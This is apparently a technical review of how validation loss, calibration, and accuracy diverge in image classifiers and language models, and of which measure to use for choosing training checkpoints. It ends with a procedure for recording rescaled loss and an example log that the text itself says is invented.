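*Operational Indirect Rate-Distortion Functions for Classification Tasks* (Miguet, Dupraz and Mary, 2026) measures distortion as classification error, so its curves show how many bits a system needs for a given accuracy. The paper uses CIFAR-100, for which the theoretical limit for a perfect classifier is the formula above for 100 classes.

The trained classifier had 80% accuracy. Sending its predicted class in full takes 6.64 bits, but an ideal classifier with the same 20% error rate would need only 4.6. The extra 2 bits or so describe the classifier's own mistakes and give no useful information about the true class.

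They also trained a network using the information-bottleneck principle, with a penalty on how much information its internal code carried about the image. By varying the penalty, they traced out a curve that stayed fairly close to the theoretical limit down to an error rate of about 25%. Beyond that, extra bits hardly helped, because the network couldn't classify the images much more accurately.

The third type of system, an autoencoder, is trained to compress and reconstruct images, without taking later classification into account. As the rate increased, reconstruction kept improving, but the accuracy of a classifier trained on the compressed code peaked at around 30 bits and then fell. Both autoencoder designs showed this pattern. This is another case in which a training objective improves while accuracy gets worse, but the objective is image reconstruction, not cross-entropy. Each point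 on the curve is a separately trained model, so the curve doesn't show what happens during a single run, and the team didn't compare the rate with validation loss.

### How many bits do the weights need?

*Rate Distortion For Model Compression* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2018) instead measures the rate of the weights, defined as the information that compressed weights must keep for the network's outputs to stay close to the original ones. Distortion here compares the compressed network's outputs with the original network's, not with the true labels, so even a very inaccurate network can have zero distortion.

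Rate-distortion measures may track performance better than the loss if memorizing examples takes more bits than learning a general rule. *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement* (2017) uses the information in the weights to predict when networks switch from underfitting random labels to overfitting them. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues, 2024) tracks a related measure during grokking, the delayed generalization that Prieto and colleagues also studied.

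Their procedure estimates the smallest file that can store a network without changing its training loss by more than a chosen amount, ε:

1. Replace each layer's weight matrix with a simpler, low-rank approximation if that saves space. A 128 × 512 matrix has 65,536 entries, but an approximation of rank 20 needs only about 12,800 numbers.
2. Round the remaining numbers to multiples of a fixed step.
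3. Check that the loss has changed by less than ε. If it has, compress the result with bzip2, an ordinary file-compression program, and record the size.
4. Repeat with other degrees of approximation and rounding, and keep the smallest size.

DeMoss and colleagues trained small transformers on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 113, with six random starts for each task. In the regularized networks, complexity rose while the networks memorized the training examples and fell as they began to get new examples right. Without regularization, complexity stayed high and the networks never generalized. The same rise and fall appeared with several values of ε.

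The result depends heavily on the compression method. Applying bzip2 directly to the weights gave an almost flat line, and the full procedure compressed the networks 30 to 40 times better. Rounding without the low-rank step did not show the rise and fall in some networks trained with weight decay.

Low complexity doesn't by itself indicate good performance. An untrained network that gives every answer a similar probability can lose most of the detail in its weights with little effect on its loss. Rising complexity isn't always a bad sign either. *The generalization phase diagram*, a forum post about the trade-off between a program's size and its errors, gives the example of French verbs. A few rules cover most of them, and adding an entry for each irregular verb makes the program longer but more accurate. Rate alone can't distinguish these useful exceptions from memorized noise.

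DeMoss and colleagues also calculated a limit on test error from the compressed size, but it was too loose to rule out any error rate. With about 2,550 training examples, as in the addition task, the formula would guarantee something only if the network compressed to less than a kilobyte.

### Direct comparisons with the loss

The studies differ in what they measured alongside the rate:

| Study | Models | Compared with | Same checkpoints? |
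|---|---|---|---|
| Goldfeld and colleagues | one small design, with and without regularization | test loss | yes |
| Galloway and colleagues | 900 idealized models per image collection | generalization gap | yes |
| Conklin and colleagues | 47 finished language models | benchmark scores | finished models only |
| Conklin and colleagues | OLMo2 7B during training | loss on web text | yes |
| Miguet and colleagues | several image-coding designs | accuracy | separately trained models |
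| DeMoss and colleagues | four arithmetic tasks, six starts each | training and test accuracy | yes |

None of these studies directly compared how well validation loss and a rate predict accuracy. The results of Galloway and colleagues and the benchmark results of Conklin and colleagues are correlations. Goldfeld and colleagues and DeMoss and colleagues changed the training method, but regularization can affect compression and accuracy separately, so their experiments don't establish that compression caused the better results.

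The computation required is another obstacle. Even for a small network, the worst-case formula of Goldfeld and colleagues gave 4 billion as the number of noise samples needed to guarantee an accurate estimate. They used 4 million after checking that more made no difference, but the number needed grows exponentially with the width of a layer. The method of DeMoss and colleagues must compress and re-evaluate each checkpoint many times.

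Soft entropy takes much less compute. Conklin and colleagues needed 10 to 70 minutes per model on two to eight high-end graphics processors, mostly to run 10,000 passages of text through the model. That is less compute than a full set of benchmarks takes, but the same run also provides the cross-entropy on those passages with almost no extra computation.

The case for measuring a rate is strongest when labelled examples are scarce, because the methods of Galloway and colleagues and of DeMoss and colleagues need only the training set. When a validation set is available, the rate has to improve on the rescaled loss, which already removes most of the effect of overconfidence. Researchers could test this fairly by saving checkpoints from many ordinary training runs and checking whether adding the rate to validation accuracy and rescaled validation loss improves predictions of accuracy on a separate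 test set.

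## Do loss and performance also diverge in language models?

Loss and performance also diverge in language models, and overconfidence is only one of the causes. A language model is a classifier whose classes are tokens (words or pieces of words). Its cross-entropy is an average over every token in a text, but people judge it on whole answers, which it writes one token at a time. A lower loss usually comes with better answers, but fine-tuning can improve a model's writing while its validation loss rises sharply, and more pretraining can lower the loss while translations get worse.

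### From tokens to answers

At each position in a text, the model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the true class is the token that comes next. Researchers often report perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss. A loss of 2.57 nats corresponds to a perplexity of about 13, the same as guessing among 13 equally likely tokens.

The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If an answer has 50 tokens and all of them must be right, a model with an average loss of L on those tokens produces it with probability e^(−50L):

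| Loss per token (nats) | Chance of producing the answer |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.005% |
| 0.10 | 0.7% |
| 0.05 | 8% |
| 0.02 | 37% |
| 0.01 | 61% |

The first step in the table lowers the loss by 0.10 and raises accuracy by less than a point. The remaining steps together lower the loss by 0.09 and raise accuracy by 60 points.

The average also weights every token equally, whether or not it matters. In "The capital of France is Paris", a model can lower its loss by predicting the first five words better without becoming more likely to name the right city.

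### Calibrated tokens and calibrated answers

A model has good next-token calibration if, for example, tokens it gives a 30% chance come next about 30% of the time. For a multiple-choice question with a one-letter answer, this is also calibration of the answer. For an open question it isn't, because the model spreads the probability of a single answer over many phrasings, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris".

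*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) measured the calibration of language models' answers by sampling 50 responses to each question and grouping those with the same meaning. The model's confidence is the share of responses in the largest group, so if 35 of the 50 responses are "Paris", its confidence is 70%. The paper reports over 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions.

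Nearly all the base models, which have had only pretraining, were well calibrated when they answered directly. On competition-level mathematics, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model had a smoothed expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.02 with short answers and 0.03 with full sentences. More accurate base models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones.

This is surprising, because pretraining scores only individual tokens. The explanation builds on the theorem of Błasiok and colleagues that a model is calibrated if and only if no remapping of its outputs would lower its loss. Suppose a model is right on only 60% of the questions where its confidence is 70%. It could lower its loss by giving less probability to every phrasing of its most probable answer. To do so, it must adjust the probabilities of its first token, so it needs some internal estimate of which answer it will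 give.

Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a model's answers are calibrated exactly when no such improvement is available. They assumed that pretraining finds the improvements that are easy to learn, and tested one consequence of this assumption. They trained small add-on modules to predict, from the question alone, how often a model would give each answer. Across 15 combinations of model size and response style, models whose answers were easy to predict this way tended to be well calibrated.

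The theorem is about loss on new text. In a single pass over a large collection, every batch is new, so memorised examples can't inflate a model's confidence. Nakkiran and colleagues add that language-model developers watch the validation loss and stop before it rises, while developers of image classifiers often keep training to improve accuracy. On this account, the good calibration of base models comes from how people train them and has little to do with language.

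In a small test, *Phases of Uncertainty* (Durai, 2025) tracked the next-token calibration of GPT-2 models as they trained on Wikipedia text. Confidence rose during training, but ECE rose only from 0.0049 to 0.0058, far below the ECEs of the overconfident image networks of 2017.

### Reinforcement learning and written-out reasoning

After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune a model on example answers, normally with cross-entropy, which is a proper loss. They then apply reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that are correct or that people prefer. A reward for correct answers, unlike cross-entropy, favors certainty even when the truth is uncertain. If one answer has a 60% chance of being right and another has 40%, a model that always gives the first earns the reward 60% of the time, while a model that gives the two answers in those proportions earns it only 52% of the time.

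Nakkiran and colleagues found that the base version of Mistral-7B and a version fine-tuned on example answers were both better calibrated than a version trained further on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Many other post-trained models were also miscalibrated, mostly because they were overconfident. On the competition problems, the post-trained Qwen3 model of the same size had calibration errors between 0.13 and 0.95, depending on the style of response. An error of 0.95 from overconfidence means that the model was almost certain of nearly all its answers, even though nearly all of them were wrong.

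Asking a model to write out its reasoning before it answers can also harm calibration. The calibration error of the Qwen3 base model rose to about 0.20 when it reasoned first. A model can't predict which answer it will reach on a hard problem before working through it, so the mechanism that keeps direct answers calibrated no longer applies.

The base models became underconfident. On grade-school problems, the most common answer was nearly always right but often had only a modest lead over the others. If 30 of 50 responses to each problem agree and the shared answer is always right, confidence is 60% and accuracy is 100%. Post-trained models with reasoning were underconfident on the grade-school problems and overconfident on the competition problems.

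### Repeated data and multiple-choice questions

Language models show the same divergence as image classifiers when developers run short of text and repeat it. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) describes a one-billion-parameter model trained for 64 epochs on 1.5 billion tokens. Its validation loss eventually rose, but its accuracy on multiple-choice benchmarks kept improving.

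These benchmarks take the option with the lowest loss as the model's answer. Suppose the right option has a loss of 40 nats and a wrong one has 42, and later the losses are 50 and 55. The model has become worse at predicting both texts but better at telling them apart. On average, the actual losses on right and wrong options both rose, and the gap between them widened.

An image classifier's class probabilities add up to one, so they can't all fall together. The options in a benchmark question are only a few of the texts a language model could produce, so they can all lose probability to other texts. The loss on the right option alone is therefore a poor guide to which option the model ranks first.

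Repeating the training data also hurt benchmark performance. Among left-to-right models trained for 96 epochs on one billion tokens, those with 8 billion parameters scored lower than those with one billion.

### Fine-tuning past the lowest validation loss

Loss and performance diverged in 2022 when OpenAI developed InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The validation loss of its supervised models began rising after one epoch of fine-tuning, but OpenAI trained them for 16 epochs because the extra training improved human ratings.

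Carlsson, Liu and colleagues took this much further in *The Hyperfitting Phenomenon* (2024). They fine-tuned language models on just 2,000 passages of 256 tokens for 20 epochs, until the training loss was almost zero. The models then continued 300 texts from Wikipedia, fiction and news using greedy decoding, which always chooses the most probable next token and usually makes a model repeat itself. Human raters compared each continuation with the one in the original text.

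| Model | Perplexity, before and after | Rated as good as the original or better, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) | 245, 467 | 4.9%, 34.3% |
| DeepSeek (7 billion) | 34, 545 | 17.1%, 45.2% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 36, 389 | 25.6%, 42.9% |
| Llama 3.1 (70 billion) | 29, 255 | 34.4%, 52.4% |

For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, this is a rise in loss of 2.4 nats per token. Fewer than 2% of the models' texts shared more than ten consecutive tokens with the training passages, so the models were not simply copying them. But greedy decoding is a weak baseline. The original 8-billion-parameter Llama already reached 38.5% with ordinary random sampling, and hyperfitting added only about four points to that.

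Overconfidence explains much of the rise in loss. On the original texts, the average probability the Llama model gave its top token rose from 48% to 74%. Li, Ding and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with TinyLlama in *Beyond Temperature* and found that the share of validation tokens the model predicted correctly stayed fairly stable as perplexity rose.

Overconfidence doesn't explain the better writing. Li and colleagues lowered the original model's temperature to 0.59, which made its predictions as certain as the hyperfitted model's. Its text remained as repetitive as before, with 40% of tokens distinct, compared with 68% for the hyperfitted model. Greedy decoding guaranteed this result, because temperature never changes the top token. Their more informative finding is that the hyperfitted model ranked a different token first at 43% of steps. Adding a fixed bonus to the tokens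 it favored didn't reproduce the effect, so the changes in ranking depend on context.

### One answer or thousands

For some tasks, such as formal proofs or code with tests, a computer can check answers. A developer can then sample many answers and keep one that passes. The relevant measure is pass@N, the chance that at least one of N samples is correct.

Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model on 12,000 mathematics problems, using cross-entropy and answers without reasoning. On 500 test problems, the results were:

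| Epoch | 1 sample | 16 samples | 256 samples | About 4,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% | 30.0% | 65.2% | 82.5% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 31.4% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 28.7% | 54.5% | 79.2% |
| 4 | 7.4% | 22.9% | 44.5% | 63.0% |

More training made a single answer more likely to be right, but it made a search through hundreds of answers less likely to succeed.

If a model gives the right answer to a problem with probability p, then pass@N for that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Raising p always raises pass@N on a single problem, but average pass@N over several problems also depends on how the probability is distributed among them. Suppose one model always solves the first of two problems and never solves the second, while another solves each with probability 0.1 per sample. With one sample, they score 50% and 10%. With 20 samples, the first still scores 50% and the second scores 88%.

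Held-out cross-entropy would also favor the second model here, because its loss is 2.3 nats and the first model's is infinite. Minimizing cross-entropy on the training problems causes the harm by making the model overconfident on new ones. Chen and colleagues confirmed that confidence in the top answer grew with each epoch and that few of the most confident answers were right.

They proposed training directly for success over N samples:

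loss = −ln(1 − (1 − p)^N)

With N = 1, this loss is cross-entropy. With N = 256, its gradient is 88% as large as cross-entropy's when p is 0.001, but only 3% as large when p is 0.02. Training therefore does little to raise p further once a correct answer is likely to appear among the N samples, much as focal loss gives less weight to well-fitted examples.

Training worked best when N was close to the number of samples drawn at test time, so no single model was best for every number of samples. The problem was milder when the models wrote out their reasoning. After five epochs, cross-entropy training reached 9.9% with one sample and 60.9% with 64, while an approximate version of the new loss reached 7.8% and 64.3%.

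For formal proofs, the team applied the loss to each proof step. With about 4,000 attempts per theorem, the success rate on the MiniF2F benchmark rose from 37.4% to at most 39.5%. Combining models trained with five different settings gave 43.6%, while the cross-entropy model reached 39.5% with the same total number of attempts. Most of that gain came from the variety of the models rather than from any one setting.

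### Lower loss, worse translations

In the cases above, loss got worse while some measure of performance improved. In *Scaling Laws for Downstream Task Performance of Large Language Models*, Isik, Ponomareva and colleagues (2024) found the reverse in translation, where loss improved while performance got worse. They pretrained a model with 3 billion parameters on web text and fine-tuned copies saved at different points in pretraining to translate from English. They measured cross-entropy on the translation task and BLEU, which scores a translation by how many short word sequences it shares with a human one.

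When the web text was half English and half the target language, more pretraining improved both cross-entropy and BLEU. When it was all English and the target was French, cross-entropy still fell smoothly, but BLEU eventually stopped improving and sometimes dropped. This happened with 42 million or 210 million tokens of translation data. With the full 21 billion, pretraining made little difference to BLEU.

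The drop in BLEU reflects fewer matching words, because BLEU's penalty for short translations never applied. COMET, another translation score, gave similar results. English-only pretraining caused no such divergence for German or Romanian. Isik and colleagues did not identify the cause. One possible cause is that cross-entropy measures how well the model predicts each word given the correct preceding words, while BLEU scores text in which each word follows the model's own earlier output.

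### Can pretraining loss predict benchmark accuracy?

Developers want to forecast a large model's abilities from small, cheap ones. Pretraining loss falls predictably as models grow, so a natural method is to forecast the loss and convert it to accuracy, but the conversion often fails. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-analysed existing results and found that task performance closely followed a linear trend in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the experiments could change the trend completely.

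Loss predicts performance best when the pretraining data stays the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) highlights a 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models with the same pretraining data and the same loss had similar abilities, even when their sizes, architectures and tokenizers differed. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) reviews earlier work which found that, in other settings, models with identical loss can differ substantially on tasks.

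Another approach relates accuracy directly to training compute, without using the loss. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports that the logarithm of accuracy follows a simple power law in compute when the ratio of training tokens to parameters is fixed.

Part of the difficulty comes from scoring that counts an answer only if it is entirely right or ranks first. As the first table in this section shows, a model can make steady progress while its accuracy stays near zero. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, made that progress visible by giving models part of a worked solution. They fitted one curve to the results at every hint level:

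accuracy = max(F, L + (A − L) × σ(aC + bH + c))

Here C is the logarithm of training compute or model size, H is the amount of help, and σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. The other letters are fitted numbers. Setting H to zero gives the forecast for the original benchmark.

One test used only models trained with up to 10²⁰ arithmetic operations to forecast the grade-school mathematics score of a model trained with 10²³. That model scored 25.9%. The forecast was within 3 points, while a standard curve fitted to the same models was 13 points too low. The help in this test came from adding the logits of a stronger model, which could see the solution, to those of the model under test. Across several model families and three benchmarks, the median error fell from 21 points to 4.3 in cases where some models scored zero without help and others didn't. Standard forecasts are least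 accurate in such cases.

So all-or-nothing scoring explains much of the failure when small models score near zero, but it doesn't explain everything. *Small-Scale Experiments* notes that better-chosen metrics reduce the irregularities without removing them. The translation scores also diverged from the loss, even though BLEU gives partial credit.

### Why generated text drifts

A model can predict human text well and still write badly, because the text it generates gradually becomes unlike its training text. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) compared a model's average entropy per token as it writes with its loss per token on human text. They call a model entropy calibrated if the two are equal, meaning that it is as uncertain while writing as its errors on human text justify.

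Base models from four families, with up to 72 billion parameters, were tested on encyclopedia articles, stories and code. Their loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly as a passage went on, but the entropy of the text they generated kept rising. An unusual token makes the next prediction less certain, which leads to more unusual tokens.

A model ten times as large had only about 11% less entropy calibration error on the two prose collections, but about 50% less on code. Cao and colleagues suggest that rare words are responsible. If the frequency of the r-th most common token is proportional to 1/r^α, the chance of generating a token that appeared only once in m training tokens scales as m^(1/α − 1). For prose, α is close to 1, so this chance hardly falls with more data. For code, α is about 1.5, so ten times as much data cuts the chance roughly in half.

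Developers usually deal with drift by lowering the temperature or excluding improbable tokens. Both make generated text more coherent but raise the loss on human text, which sometimes contains improbable tokens. If an excluded token appears in the human text, the loss is infinite. Temperature scaling normally lowers an overconfident classifier's loss. Lowering the temperature raises the loss here because the base model's predictions on human text are already about right, and the extra certainty only compensates for errors in the model's own writing. Instruction tuning, like a lower temperature, reduced entropy and raised the loss, and some of the largest models ended up with too little entropy.

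Cao and colleagues proved that this cost is avoidable in principle. Their method lowers the probability of tokens that are likely to lead to very uncertain text later on:

new probability ∝ exp((1 + α) ln p − α × expected future entropy)

In this formula, α is a weight fitted separately for each position in the text. If a model can predict future entropy accurately, the adjusted model is nearly entropy calibrated and its loss is no higher than before. The method is impractical because it needs a separate predictor for every position and every possible next token.

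## What should be monitored during training, and which checkpoint should be kept?

A developer who can rescale a network's probabilities after training should usually keep the checkpoint with the lowest validation cross-entropy after temperature scaling. If only the top class matters, validation accuracy is a reasonable alternative. If people will use the probabilities without rescaling, raw validation cross-entropy is suitable. In most experiments, the choice of measure changed test loss by a few percent and accuracy by less than a percentage point, but in one comparison, choosing by raw loss lowered accuracy by four points.

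### Judging checkpoints after rescaling and averaging

Ranjan, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *Post-Hoc Reversal*, ran the first large study of this choice. Developers often improve a network after training, but they usually pick the checkpoint first. The team tested whether it is better to apply the improvements at every epoch and then pick. They studied three improvements:

- temperature scaling
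- weight averaging, which averages the weights of all the checkpoints so far in one training run
- ensembling, which averages the rescaled logits of eight separately trained networks

Many of their experiments used CIFAR-10 images labelled by human annotators. About 9%, 17% or 40% of the labels were wrong, depending on how the team combined the annotators' answers, and the validation and test sets had these errors as well as the training set. They also trained networks to recognise 62 kinds of land use in satellite images, which don't always show enough to identify the correct one.

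The table shows test results for weight averaging plus temperature scaling. "Before" means the team chose the epoch from the ordinary validation curve, and "after" means they chose it from the curve of the averaged and rescaled network.

| Data | Loss, before | Loss, after | Error, before | Error, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, original labels | 0.269 | 0.270 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 9% wrong | 0.663 | 0.585 | 17.1% | 17.0% |
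| CIFAR-10, 17% wrong | 0.968 | 0.907 | 27.1% | 24.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 40% wrong | 1.483 | 1.443 | 46.1% | 44.1% |
| Satellite images | 1.627 | 1.554 | 42.7% | 39.9% |

Choosing the checkpoint afterwards helped on all the noisy data and made no difference on the original labels. Ranjan and colleagues expect little benefit when labels are clean, regularization is strong or data are plentiful, because the ordinary curve then keeps improving and both methods pick similar epochs.

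Temperature scaling never changes the top class, so weight averaging accounts for all the improvement in error. The team suggest that averaging partly cancels the effects of memorised wrong labels, because the network changed its prediction from one epoch to the next about twice as often on mislabelled training images as on correctly labelled ones.

The table doesn't separate the two contributions to loss, but the training curves give some indication. On the satellite images, the raw loss of single networks was lowest after 2 epochs, at 1.58, and had risen to 2.83 by epoch 50. Their error at epoch 48 was about 43.2%, the same as at the epochs with the best validation error. After temperature scaling, the loss followed the error much more closely, and the last checkpoints did well on both. When 40% of the training labels were wrong, the fitted temperature also rose as training continued, as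 expected if overconfidence was growing.

Adding the ensemble lowered the satellite error further, to 34.9% when the team chose the epoch after ensembling and 38.0% when they chose it before. The ensemble requires eight training runs, and all eight networks must process every new image.

The best learning-rate schedule also depended on when the schedules were compared. On the satellite images, a constant learning rate gave the worst results of three schedules for single networks, but the best after averaging and ensembling. A developer who plans to average networks should therefore compare training settings after averaging too.

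The team found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on 8,850 conversations. Averaging and rescaling before choosing the epoch lowered perplexity from 3.76 to 3.46, a drop in cross-entropy of 0.08 nats per token. The share of next tokens that the model got wrong fell from 32.8% to 29.7%, compared with 30.8% when they chose the epoch first. But the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, rose only from 46.6% to 47.0%.

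### Stopping on the rescaled loss

Berta and colleagues tested temperature scaling without weight averaging or ensembling, so their study is the more direct test of the rescaled loss. They trained a ResNet-18 and a wide ResNet ten times each on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. Each run lasted 300 epochs, with 10% of the training images held out for validation. They then applied temperature scaling to every selected checkpoint, regardless of which measure was used to select it.

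| Network and data | Test loss, chosen by raw loss | By accuracy | By rescaled loss | Test accuracy, chosen by raw loss | By accuracy | By rescaled loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.161 | 0.155 | 0.154 | 94.6% | 95.1% | 95.1% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 1.015 | 1.001 | 0.983 | 73.2% | 73.1% | 73.0% |
| ResNet-18, SVHN | 0.120 | 0.124 | 0.119 | 96.9% | 96.9% | 97.0% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.123 | 0.122 | 0.120 | 95.9% | 96.4% | 96.3% |
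| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.798 | 0.791 | 0.771 | 78.4% | 78.6% | 78.5% |
| Wide ResNet, SVHN | 0.109 | 0.112 | 0.109 | 97.3% | 97.3% | 97.3% |

Of these three measures, the rescaled loss always led to the lowest test loss or tied for it. The advantage over raw loss was clearest on CIFAR-100, at about 3%, and close to zero on SVHN. Accuracy with the rescaled loss was never more than 0.2 points below the best of the three, and on CIFAR-10 it was 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than with raw loss.

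The comparison somewhat favors the rescaled loss, because the final test also applied temperature scaling. That is fair for a developer who intends to rescale, but it doesn't show which checkpoint has the best probabilities without rescaling. The learning-rate schedule and regularization strength also affected how calibration error changed during training, so the gain will vary between training recipes.

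The Brier score did about as well as the rescaled loss on CIFAR-10 and SVHN but no better than raw loss on CIFAR-100. Berta and colleagues suggest the Brier score for developers who don't want to fit a temperature at every epoch.

They also tested two kinds of neural network and XGBoost, which builds a long series of decision trees, on 196 tabular data sets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples each. For each data set, they made five random splits and tried 30 random settings of each model. They used the same validation examples to choose the settings, the stopping point and the temperature.

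On most of the 65 data sets with at least 10,000 examples, choosing the checkpoint by rescaled loss lowered the test loss. Choosing by accuracy often gave a poor loss, even after temperature scaling. Choosing by rescaled loss frequently gave better accuracy than choosing by raw loss, and sometimes better accuracy than choosing by accuracy. Results on smaller data sets were very noisy, and the advantage of rescaled loss became visible at roughly 10,000 examples, which corresponds to a validation set of 1,600.

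In these experiments, early stopping based on raw loss ended training earliest on average, while using rescaled loss or accuracy ended it later. This fits the usual order in deep learning, in which calibration error reaches its minimum before refinement error.

### Choosing by raw loss or by accuracy

Kallel, Tölle and colleagues (April 2026) show in *Do Not Imitate, Reinforce* that choosing the checkpoint with the lowest raw validation loss can hurt test performance when that minimum comes early. They were mainly testing a new training method based on reinforcement learning, but they also trained ordinary ResNet-34 classifiers five times on each of ten image data sets. They reported test results for the checkpoints with the lowest validation loss and those with the highest validation accuracy.

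| Data | Accuracy, chosen by loss | Accuracy, chosen by accuracy | ECE, chosen by loss | ECE, chosen by accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.6% | 92.7% | 4.9% | 5.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 9% wrong labels | 85.7% | 87.5% | 1.1% | 10.0% |
| Dog breeds | 82.1% | 83.8% | 8.5% | 9.8% |
| Skin lesions | 76.3% | 78.4% | 4.6% | 16.8% |
| Retinal scans | 86.2% | 86.0% | 8.4% | 11.5% |

Over all ten data sets, choosing the checkpoint by accuracy raised average accuracy by 1.4 points and average ECE by 3.2 points. On CIFAR-10, the checkpoints with the lowest loss made over 50% more errors than the most accurate ones. This gap is much larger than in Berta and colleagues' experiments, perhaps because Kallel and colleagues kept the learning rate constant. Their ordinary classifiers reached their lowest loss early in training, well before their accuracy peaked.

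They didn't apply temperature scaling, so we can't tell how much of the extra calibration error it would have removed. It would probably have removed a good deal, since the ordinary classifiers were mostly overconfident. In the domain-shift study by Liu and colleagues, for example, rescaling the most accurate checkpoints lowered the loss more than choosing different checkpoints did.

### Choosing a checkpoint and deciding when to stop

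Many developers use one measure both to rank checkpoints and to end training. They set a patience, such as 10 epochs, and stop if the measure hasn't improved for that long. Apicella and colleagues found that a measure can work well for ranking checkpoints but poorly for deciding when to stop. Choosing checkpoints by accuracy often worked well when every run continued to its planned end, but also using accuracy to stop training could leave a larger gap between the chosen checkpoint and the best available one.

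One likely reason is that accuracy moves in steps and can stay flat for many epochs while the network is still learning. Monitoring the rescaled loss can also stop training too early. In some of Ranjan and colleagues' runs, temperature scaling produced a loss curve that fell, rose and then fell again, although the raw curve had only one dip. If resources allow, a developer should train to the planned end, save checkpoints along the way and choose among them afterwards. Otherwise, a long patience is safer, and it should extend past any scheduled cut in the learning rate, since a cut can bring a sudden improvement.

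### An alternative to temperature scaling

The rescaled loss overstates refinement error when one temperature can't correct the miscalibration. Popordanoska, Gruber and colleagues (2023), in *Consistent and Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation of Proper Calibration Errors*, estimate refinement error without fitting a temperature. For each validation example h, they estimate the true class frequencies among examples with similar outputs:

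ĉₕ = Σⱼ k(sₕ, sⱼ) yⱼ / Σⱼ k(sₕ, sⱼ), summing over all examples j except h

Here sⱼ is the network's list of probabilities for example j, and yⱼ is the example's label, a list with 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. The weight k is large when two outputs are similar. The average entropy of these estimated frequencies is the estimate of refinement error, and subtracting it from the raw loss gives the calibration error. With suitable weights, the estimate's bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n and its typical error in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of examples.

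This method can detect errors that differ between classes, which temperature scaling can't. But the result depends on how quickly the weights fall with distance. If they fall too quickly, each ĉₕ is almost a copy of the nearest example's label, its entropy is near zero, and the network seems to separate the classes perfectly. This problem gets worse with many classes, because few examples have similar outputs. The method also compares every pair of examples, which means about 25 million ordered pairs for a validation set of 5,000.

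*A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond* (Gruber, 2024) includes this estimator in a broader theory in which every proper loss has its own calibration error. A developer who judges a network by its Brier score can therefore split that score in the same way. For routine monitoring, the rescaled loss is simpler, and more direct evidence supports using it to choose checkpoints.

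### What to record at each evaluation

The following procedure needs no extra passes through the network, because it calculates everything from the validation logits:

```
at each evaluation during training:
    z, y     = logits and true labels of the validation examples
    accuracy = share of examples whose largest logit is the true class
    losses   = cross-entropy of softmax(z) on each example
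    raw      = mean of losses
    T        = temperature that minimises mean cross-entropy of softmax(z / T)
    rescaled = mean cross-entropy of softmax(z / T)
    record accuracy, raw, rescaled, raw - rescaled, T,
           and the 95th and 99th percentiles of losses
    save the checkpoint and z

after training:
    compare checkpoints on the chosen measure, example by example
    keep the best checkpoint and fit its final temperature
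    evaluate it once on the test set
```

The difference between the validation loss before and after temperature scaling estimates the calibration error that a single temperature can remove. It can't be negative, because a temperature of 1 leaves the loss unchanged. A fitted temperature above 1 means the network is overconfident overall, and one below 1 means it is underconfident.

The percentiles show whether a small group of examples is driving the raw loss. If the 99th percentile keeps rising while most losses fall, the developer should look at the worst examples. Some may have wrong labels, and others may belong to a kind of input that the training set lacks.

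Saving the logits at each evaluation makes it possible to calculate other measures later. For 5,000 examples and 100 classes, each save takes about 2 megabytes at 32-bit precision.

Berta and colleagues find the temperature by bisection, repeatedly halving the range that must contain the best value. Thirty steps are enough. To guard against a validation set with no mistakes, they mix the rescaled probabilities with the uniform distribution, giving it a weight of 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of validation examples. With 5,000 examples and ten classes, every class then has a probability of at least about 1 in 50,000, so no single loss can exceed 10.8 nats.

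### Reading the log

These numbers are invented. They describe a network with 5,000 validation examples, evaluated at five epochs.

| Epoch | Accuracy | Raw loss | Rescaled loss | Difference | Temperature | 99th percentile of loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 88.0% | 0.360 | 0.358 | 0.002 | 1.1 | 2.9 |
| 20 | 90.0% | 0.330 | 0.320 | 0.010 | 1.2 | 3.3 |
| 30 | 90.2% | 0.385 | 0.318 | 0.067 | 1.6 | 4.9 |
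| 40 | 89.2% | 0.392 | 0.301 | 0.091 | 1.8 | 5.3 |
| 50 | 88.9% | 0.470 | 0.336 | 0.134 | 2.0 | 6.8 |

Raw loss would choose epoch 20, accuracy would choose epoch 30, and rescaled loss would choose epoch 40.

From epoch 20 to 30, the raw loss rises by 0.055 nats and the temperature rises from 1.2 to 1.6, but accuracy and rescaled loss barely move. Only the overconfidence has grown, so the developer should keep training and correct the confidence at the end. Stopping here because of the raw loss would miss the improvement at epoch 40.

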